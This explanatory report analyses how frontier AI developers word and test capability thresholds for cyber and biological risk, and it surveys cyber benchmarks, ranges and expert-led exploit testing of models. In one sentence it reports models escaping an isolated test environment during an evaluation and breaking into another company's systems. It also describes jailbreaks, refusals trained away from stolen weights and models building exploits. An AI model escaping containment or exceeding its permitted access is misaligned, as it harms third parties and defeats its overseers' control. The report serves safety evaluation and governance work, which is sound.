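# Judging whether dangerous AI capabilities can be exploited in practice: capability thresholds for cyber and biological risk

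## What a capability threshold is and what it is meant to decide

Developers of the most advanced AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for skills that could help someone do severe harm. Serious cyberattacks and biological weapons get most of the attention. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, named in advance, at which the developer commits to adding safeguards or holding the model back. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a skill the model has, such as training it to refuse, classifiers that catch dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy).

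The evaluation is meant to show whether a model has reached the threshold, but a score records only what the model did on a set of tasks. The threshold exists because of harm in the world, and whether harm follows depends on who has the model, what else they need and who is defending against them. No test directly measures exploitability in practice, which is whether a particular kind of actor could turn the model's skill into real damage, given the costs and obstacles they would meet.

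Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes tests that vary in how closely they resemble a real attack. The cheapest method compares a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. In a more targeted method, the developer starts with a threat model, an account of who would cause harm and by what steps. The developer then identifies a bottleneck, a step at which most would-be attackers fail, and tests whether the model helps with it. If novices fail at laboratory work, for example, the developer tests whether the model can coach them through it. The most realistic and expensive method simulates a large part of an attack. One group of novices tries a harmless version of the task with the model, and another group tries it without. The difference in their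 success is the model's uplift.

### Why the line is drawn at capability

Most industries that do dangerous work limit risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold for AI might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

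Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because nobody can estimate AI risk reliably. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that AI developers lack the long record of well-understood failures that aviation regulators have. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so regulators use it as a first filter. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Capability is easier to assess than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power, and most companies have settled on it.

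Capability thresholds use capability as a measurable proxy for risk, but the same capability is more or less dangerous depending on how many malicious people want to use it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to mass harm and neglected how likely that was. They propose deciding the tolerable risk first, modelling the routes to harm, and working back to the capability at which the risk would become too great. Two years later, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) still judged that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification.

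### If a model can do X

A capability threshold matters only because of the commitment attached to it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or even development until they are. In its worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires the developer both to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice and to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. Both requirements are necessary because users can "jailbreak" a model, talking it out of its refusals, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

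Capability thresholds are attractive partly for political reasons. People who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same commitment as people who think such models will never arrive, because the second group thinks it will require little beyond some testing.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, credits the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, with first suggesting policies of this kind. Anthropic was the first major company to publish one, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy addressed catastrophes that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in 2024 with a Frontier Safety Framework built around "critical capability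 levels". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated (UK Government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Companies could define those thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the resulting thresholds as largely qualitative or capability-based.

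All of these policies have changed. Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026, and in August Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was reworking its framework too. The breach began during a cyber evaluation, when OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

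### Ladders and gates

Most of the impressive things AI models can now do endanger nobody. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a dangerous capability as a skill that materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The capability is significantly dangerous when that change lets more people cause the harm, or lets them cause it much faster, more reliably, on a larger scale or with less chance of discovery.

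A model's skill lets someone do something new only if it removes what was stopping them. Suppose a model writes excellent bread recipes. A person with no oven bakes no more bread than before, and a professional baker gains almost nothing because she could already bake well. The model helps the person who has an oven and flour but whose loaves keep failing because he can't tell when the dough is ready.

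Musheno describes capability thresholds using a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach that point, including expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Every actor starts with some of these resources, though a state has most of them and a lone novice has few. AI can supply some of what is missing, such as an explanation of uranium enrichment, but not physical equipment such as centrifuges. Cyber operations run entirely on computers, so a model can do much of what they require by itself.

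CSIS derives from this a list of what an evaluation should establish, though few benchmark scores come with even half of that information. Testers should specify the harmful outcome, the actor and what the actor already has. They should identify the bottleneck that the model weakens and measure the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. They should also record which physical constraints and human interventions remain, and whether the same skill helps defenders.

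The image of a gate has a weakness, because an actor either reaches a gate or doesn't, while real attempts succeed with some probability. A model that raises a novice's chances from one in a thousand to one in fifty may matter a great deal, even though any particular novice would probably still fail. But the image is a good corrective to treating a test score as a measure of danger.

### From a test to a release

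A threshold policy has five steps, each of which can fail in a different way. The developer writes the threshold, tests the model on proxies for the harm, and infers from the results what the model could do in real conditions. Someone then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. Finally, the developer chooses safeguards and a release condition, meaning who can use the model and how: internal use only, vetted users, a public service, or weights that anyone can download. OpenAI documented most of this sequence for its GPT-6 Astra model in August and September 2026.

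A capability threshold first needs clear wording. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", is fairly concrete compared with others. It covers roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that industry thresholds often don't make clear whether they apply to the model alone or to the model in the hands of a particular attacker. A company that assumes such a threshold refers to novices may never test what an expert could do with the same model.

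The ideal test, as the Carnegie Endowment describes it, would ask reasonably talented people without deep expertise to make and release a real weapon, some with the model and some without. Nobody can run that experiment, whatever their budget, so developers mostly use tests that are much easier than causing the harm itself. A model that cannot answer basic questions about biology is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, so failing such a test helps to show that the model is below the threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence, and does not show that the model has reached the threshold.

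Scores will also be too low if testers put too little effort into capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance with better prompts, tools, further training and computing budget. A model that has memorised the answers will score too high. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, and OpenAI suspected that test material had leaked into its training data. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better than its predecessor on that version too, and during the test it discovered and used two zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who could have fixed them.

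There is less evidence about whether test results hold under real conditions. A laboratory study can overstate the danger because it gives participants a clear goal, equipment and materials, all of which an attacker would have to obtain alone. Studies can also understate the danger. Frontier Model Forum warns that a small trial may miss a real effect, and that tests of a single model overlook attackers who combine several. OpenAI made its testing of Astra more realistic by having experts direct the model at a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built a complete chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. This is strong evidence about breaking software, but weaker evidence about choosing a victim, getting the file opened and staying unnoticed afterwards.

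Someone then has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that the model met the threshold. The evidence does not always become clear so quickly. Anthropic (2026) found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that risk was low, but the results did not provide a strong argument that risk was high. Other developers reported uncertainty too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings or that they could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold.

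Who sets and applies the threshold is a separate worry. In 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, but called it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

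A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released if it has adequate safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the lower "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, tightened its security and monitoring, and trained the model to refuse more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release on 3 September, two days after the company had declared the threshold met. Whether that was reasonable depends almost entirely on how well the safeguards work. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for the previous model. Classifiers and monitoring provide further protection when the model fails to refuse.

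### Three claims that people run together

"This model is dangerous" can mean that it did something alarming in a test, that a given actor could cause serious harm with it, or that the version on sale will let people do so. Often one of these is true and another is not. Testers often use a version that refuses few requests, since they want to measure the model's underlying capabilities. What a criminal gang could achieve with that version depends on which steps of an attack the gang can already carry out. What customers can do with the product also depends on its safeguards, which is why some company policies require a second risk assessment once the safeguards are in place.

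This mistake is easy to make with Astra's results. OpenAI's published exploit results reflect the access it gives through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, not the default public version, so the perfect benchmark score does not describe what an ordinary subscriber gets. The 91.5% refusal rate does not measure what Astra can do, because a thief with the weights could train the refusals away. Neither figure measures how much a moderately skilled gang would gain compared with an intelligence service that already employs people to write exploits. Exposure also depends on how the model is released. Anterola and colleagues treat a public service as the baseline, place restricted access below it, and allow downloadable weights to rank above it, because users can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections.

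## How developers word their thresholds and what the wording leaves open

In September 2026, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber, based on a definition it had published sixteen months earlier. Google DeepMind would have judged the same model by a threshold that is constructed differently, and Anthropic had dropped the cyber category from its policy that February.

### The current texts

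OpenAI's framework sets two levels for each kind of risk. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical model opens a new route with no ready precedent. A model is High for cyber if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can build working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

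OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give a "novice" "meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat. A model is Critical if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if the model, connected to laboratory equipment, could make a regulated or new threat without human intervention. OpenAI compares the expert's new threat to agents in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class, such as smallpox.

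This wording, from April 2025, still applied to the Astra verdict, which came two weeks after OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the EU, repeats most of the High and Critical wording under the names Tier 2 and Tier 3. Tier 2 for cyber also names an actor that the original does not, requiring that the model give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

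In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the critical capability level for cyber when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April revision, introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not yet severe. One of them covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), but none covers cyber.

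Anthropic changes its wording most often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fifth version in under five months. The policy distinguishes CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, for novel ones. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Now the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks like a substantive change, since a model that greatly speeds up a team of good experts but couldn't replace world-leading specialists fits the old description better than the new one.

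### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic never finished defining a cyber threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed the skills that worried the company, including finding new chains of zero-day exploits, writing complex malware and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. It added that "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". That was reasonable to admit, because a company can see that a skill is dangerous without knowing where to set the threshold or what protection would be enough.

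The February 2026 rewrite removed the cyber category, and Anterola and colleagues point out that it did so without settling either question. Anthropic kept testing models for cyber skills, but no result would oblige it to add safeguards. The rewrite also introduced regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic describes as quantifying the risk from all its deployed models. The company had by then found pre-set levels more ambiguous than it expected, which might explain a general retreat from fixed thresholds but not why it removed the cyber category and kept the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

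Anthropic's policy still seems to have no cyber threshold. None of the changes Anthropic described for versions 3.1 to 3.3 concerned cyber. On 20 July, twelve days after version 3.4 took effect, Anterola and colleagues still recorded no Anthropic cyber threshold, although they were citing version 3.0. Anthropic may still hold a model back, and since April its policy has explicitly allowed it to pause development whenever it thinks fit. But without a cyber threshold, nobody can show that the company broke a commitment by not doing so.

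### The words that need a judge

OpenAI's Critical level requires exploits in "many" systems, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether this means many products, kinds of product or machines. It based its verdict on Astra largely on expert-led work against one browser and one operating system. These are two products, but they could run on an enormous number of machines, since a popular browser runs on a large share of the world's computers, and it is defensible to count either products or machines.

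OpenAI's 2025 framework refers to "reasonably hardened" targets at the High level and "hardened" ones at the Critical level. The word "reasonably" matters because at Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Engineers harden a modern browser by isolating its parts, so that an attacker must exploit several flaws in a row. It is less clear whether a hospital with up-to-date software and one overworked security officer counts as hardened. The word "hardened" also ties the threshold more to the difficulty of an attack than to the damage it does. A model could cause terrible harm by shutting down dozens of badly defended water plants without breaching a hardened system.

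The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compared member companies' texts as of May 2025 and found that every company described the help a model must give to reach a threshold as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The companies had no common measure of help, so each had to decide for itself how much was too much.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 text, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI's High level for biology does not make clear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. If 1,000 novices a year tried to make a weapon with the model's help, a 0.01% success rate would mean about one success every ten years, while a 100% rate would mean 1,000 every year. A company could adopt either figure, or any in between, and still be applying its published threshold.

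Stein-Perlman is less alarmed about the consequences than this might suggest. If a model runs only on the company's own servers, someone will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything large happens, and the company can withdraw the model. I wouldn't rely on that for a contagious pathogen, because the first misuse anyone notices could already be the catastrophe.

OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Microsoft would class the same person as a "medium-skilled actor", a term it illustrates with the example of a STEM education. The texts also differ on what the person must achieve and on what the tester should compare the result with.

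| Threshold, as of May 2025 | Whom the model helps | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (a forerunner of CB-1) | People with basic STEM backgrounds, funding and up to a year | Obtain, produce or deploy a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | Cause a mass-casualty event | Not stated |
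| Amazon | A non-expert | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other public research and tools |

Anthropic's threshold joins production and release with "or", while Amazon's joins them with "and". A model that could coach someone through production but was useless for release might therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and stay below Amazon's.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on the phrase "severe scale," which it doesn't quantify. OpenAI gives two sets of figures. In its Preparedness Framework, severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which follows the new laws, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The financial figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

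"Expected harm" is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe and a thousand extra $1 million frauds a year both come to $1 billion a year. A reader who takes "severe scale" to describe the total would treat the two alike, but one who takes it to describe a single event would count only the catastrophe.

### Skill, harm and the point of comparison

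Anterola and colleagues sort the cyber thresholds into two types. OpenAI's are capability-based, so they apply once the model can do certain things, while Google DeepMind's is outcome-based, so it applies once the model would add enough harm. The two types overlap somewhat, because Google DeepMind works out its levels by tracing the main paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need, and OpenAI's biology threshold depends on what a novice could achieve with the model's help.

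A tester can check a capability threshold in a laboratory. To apply an outcome threshold, someone must also estimate who would use the model and against what defences. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The advantage of an outcome threshold is that it tracks what people care about. However, a model can cross an outcome threshold without changing. It may fall below the threshold if hospitals repair their networks, or rise above it if a large criminal group takes up AI.

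Any claim that a model adds harm needs a baseline, and developers have chosen different ones. Suppose 1% of novices could complete some laboratory task with the open internet, 4% with the best model already on sale and 5% with a new model. The new model raises the success rate fivefold compared with the internet, but by only one percentage point compared with existing AI. If every later model also adds one point, none will look alarming compared with its predecessor, even when half of all novices can do the task.

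The Frontier Model Forum calls this the "shifting goalpost" problem and gives it as the reason for fixing the baseline to a year. But the comparison with 2021 measures only how much more dangerous the world has become with AI. A company deciding whether to withhold a model also needs to know how much harm that would prevent, which may be very little if attackers can download an equally good one.

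Both questions are legitimate, and developers tend to ask them at different stages. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. But after applying the threshold, when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how few protections they have. OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards when another developer's model already poses the danger, though Stein-Perlman notes that OpenAI promises to stay more protective than that developer. OpenAI's cyber levels have no explicit baseline. The High level refers to "existing bottlenecks", which could mean those of 2021 or those that remain today.

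### One invented model, three cyber policies

A hypothetical model can break into the network of a mid-sized company with competent, ordinary defences. It works alone from first access to stealing files and succeeds in six attempts out of ten. It uses known flaws and standard methods, and has never produced a zero-day exploit for an up-to-date browser or phone.

This model meets OpenAI's High threshold if the network counts as "reasonably hardened" and six successes in ten count as automation. It doesn't meet the Critical threshold, because it doesn't break hardened systems with zero-days or invent new forms of attack. OpenAI would need stronger security, as well as safeguards against misuse before releasing the model.

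Whether a model meets Google DeepMind's threshold depends on what limits the criminals who use it. Suppose they already carry out 2,000 intrusions of this kind a year without generative AI, each causing $1 million in harm. If they can break in easily by buying stolen passwords, but lack people to negotiate ransoms and launder the money, the model might add 100 intrusions a year, or $100 million in harm, which is hard to call severe scale beside OpenAI's figures. If breaking in is the bottleneck, the same model might add 5,000 intrusions a year, or $5 billion in harm.

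Under a policy without a cyber threshold, Anthropic would reach no formal verdict, but it could describe the result in a Risk Report and voluntarily add safeguards. Under its May 2025 policy, the model would have fallen into a category that Anthropic was monitoring but had not yet set a threshold for.

The thresholds can also differ in the opposite direction. A second model might never complete an attack alone but make skilled criminals ten times faster. Google DeepMind's threshold could easily cover it. Stein-Perlman reads OpenAI's High level as requiring automation, and worries that models will give human attackers a massive boost before they automate anything. But the phrase "including by automating" can also be read to mean that automation is only one way to remove a bottleneck, and Tier 2's reference to uplift supports this broader reading. Two careful readers could therefore disagree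 about whether this model reaches OpenAI's High level.

### How the frameworks scored

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper scores each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

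Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from not doing things that at least one competitor already does. For risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes setting thresholds, the median was 17%, and adopting every best practice would have yielded only 39%, the lowest of any part.

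All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. This score is the closest thing to a measure of precision. Stelling and colleagues attribute the low scores to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" used without measurable conditions. They also found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification.

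These scores depend partly on the criteria used. The assessors wanted companies to state tolerable risk as a probability and a severity, which few people think anyone can yet estimate well for AI, so a framework built on capability thresholds tends to score lower. But they would also have accepted measurable conditions described in words, and mostly didn't find those either. They acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

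### The case for loose wording

Anthropic's early experience is evidence that precise rules go out of date. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. A year later, the company reported that it had finished one round three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation. It had also replaced some placeholder tests with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment for this. Following the policy to the letter would have produced worse testing in both cases. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and extended the interval between evaluations to six months.

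Numerical thresholds can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's February 2026 policy defined a threshold for AI research as compressing two years of past AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified the definition within six weeks.

A precise threshold is also easier to game. If it were 80% on a named benchmark, a company could stay below it by testing half-heartedly. A company could also cross it by accident if the answers leaked into its training data, as OpenAI suspected had happened with one of Astra's tests. Broad wording lets a company discount a bad score, but it also allows for caution. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, which it might not have done under a rule that required a particular test result.

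This argument supports revising tests and numbers often, but it is much weaker support for leaving ordinary words undefined. Even with rapid progress, OpenAI could state whether "many" refers to products or machines, or roughly what share of novices it has in mind. Companies could keep a broad description of the danger and publish dated, specific indicators under it, replacing them as tests stop being informative. They already have the beginnings of such a system. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model is approaching a critical level, and OpenAI decides in advance what test performance would suggest a model has reached a new tier. But OpenAI's published cyber tiers, which it calls "measurable thresholds", contain no numbers.

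California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation, and a regulator would struggle to prove one against a company that had promised only to act on "meaningful" uplift.

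## Cyber tests and what a real attack needs beyond them

A developer that has promised to act once its model can attack "hardened" systems needs a way to test whether it can. Testers use five kinds of cyber test, ranging from written questions to experts directing a model at software that people rely on. More realistic tests cost more, and passing them is stronger evidence of capability, but none reproduces a complete attack on an organisation that is trying to stop it.

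### Questions and puzzles

In a knowledge test, the model answers questions about security and testers count the correct answers. As with basic biology questions, a failure is more informative than a pass, because a pass shows little more than that the model has learned textbook material. Testers have largely stopped relying on these tests. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, compiles about fifteen cyber benchmarks, none of which is a knowledge test.

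In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a vulnerable computer system. The model gets tools and a limited budget to retrieve it. A submitted flag is either right or wrong, so scoring is simple and hard to dispute. OpenAI's models' scores on such challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. No model could complete the expert-level challenges set by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

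RAND, a US research institute, studied what such puzzles imply for human attackers. In its first experiment, novices and more technical participants had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The AI gave them no statistically significant advantage, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands by itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The title goes slightly further than the experiment, because the researchers ran the program themselves instead of recruiting a second group of novices. Still, the only steps where a novice seems likely to have got stuck are installing the software and dealing with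 processes that hung.

Solving a puzzle shows that the model has a particular skill, but not that it could combine dozens of such skills or use them on a system where nobody has planted a weakness.

### Exploits for known flaws

To do harm with a software flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which uses the flaw to make a program do something its owner would never allow. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can build exploits for 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to get code running with privileges it should not have, and it proves success by retrieving a protected flag. Another AI system then reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended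 flaw.

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17.5% of the total) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%). Not all of the flaws can be exploited. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% can, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the exploitable ones.

Wang and colleagues had switched off standard defences for these runs. They then repeated the successful cases with the defences on.

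| Model | Flaws exploited, defences off | Same flaws, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models combined | 38 | 0 |

The defences stopped most exploits, including every one built by the four weakest models, but were much less effective against the strongest. A company that had tested GPT-5.4 only with the defences on would have seen almost nothing to worry about, but the company's next model built seven times as many exploits.

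Cost would not stop many attackers at this step. GPT-5.5 used about $35 of computing per attempt, failures included, or roughly $260 per working exploit with defences off. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags, 69 of them through a flaw other than the intended one. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases from the main score so that they can compare models on the same task, but a different flaw would serve an attacker just as well.

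A high score on ExploitGym does not show that the model could have found the flaw unaided or that anyone could get the exploit to a victim. It also does not reflect how the product most people can buy would perform. When the researchers turned OpenAI's ordinary safety filters back on, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic now releases each of its top models in two forms. Fable has strong cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved.

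Capability has kept rising since ExploitGym appeared in May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5, another recent model, on ExploitGym and nearly all of the card's other cyber tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which covers only 41 flaws, all in V8, but keeps the standard defences on.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must complete a chain of steps. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance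 rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts the following month.

AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April. AISI warned that this was weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. In May the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that had used the April failure to rule out this capability would have been wrong within weeks.

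*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger set of tests, built at Fudan University in China. In one part, the model receives only the address of a real web application and must find and exploit its flaws. This part covers 110 flaws across 15 applications. In the other part, the model starts at the entry point of a simulated company network and tries to spread. There are eight of these networks, with 156 computers in total. GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With hints about the location and type of the weaknesses, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in knowing where to look, which is information that ExploitGym provides at the start.

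Some of the Fudan networks contain security software and honeypots, which are decoy computers meant to catch intruders. The models got past some of the defences, but they also triggered honeypots and left signs that a defender could have noticed. AISI's ranges could not have exposed this weakness, since they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI is now building ranges with active defences, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

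Models are still improving at complete operations, though by less than results on The Last Ones might suggest. The security company Irregular runs a set of end-to-end scenarios similar to a range. Epoch AI reports that on these scenarios Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7% of its runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

### Experts and models on live software

In the most realistic tests, security engineers direct a model at software that people use and review its findings, with no flag or answer sheet to check them against. A finding counts if it is real, and its importance depends on what an attacker could do with it.

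AISI's engineers worked this way on a cloud computing system. A model found a five-step chain that an ordinary user could follow to reach other users' data. That search cost under £150, and the whole project under £1,000. AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem. OpenAI's expert-led work with Astra also took this approach.

Companies that used Mythos Preview on their own software were mostly impressed. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of attack testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in May 2026 and found 262% more than the 2025 baseline.

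Whether the model itself caused this surge is less clear. Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for that much searching. The clearest evidence against crediting the model comes from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did notably better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits and perhaps a modest one in finding flaws.

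Work on live software is the best available evidence that a model's cyber skills carry over outside the laboratory. But it is poor evidence of what novices could do with the model, because in this work experts choose the target, notice when the model is wasting time and recognise an important result.

### Errors in both directions

Contamination can inflate a score, as OpenAI suspected with Astra's first ExploitBench result. ExploitGym is less prone to this because few full solutions to its tasks are public, but a model may still have memorized flaws in old software. Testers also tend to choose targets they know or suspect are vulnerable, whereas a criminal who wants the records of one particular hospital can't be sure its systems are vulnerable.

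Tests also make it easier to recover from mistakes. In ExploitGym, the model can request a fresh copy of the target whenever it breaks something, and AISI tells models when they have solved a challenge. A real attacker cannot reset a company's network, and crashing a server may alert the victim. Breaking in is also rarely the goal. The attacker still has to turn access into money or damage without being caught, and a model that usually succeeds at each step may seldom complete the whole attack.

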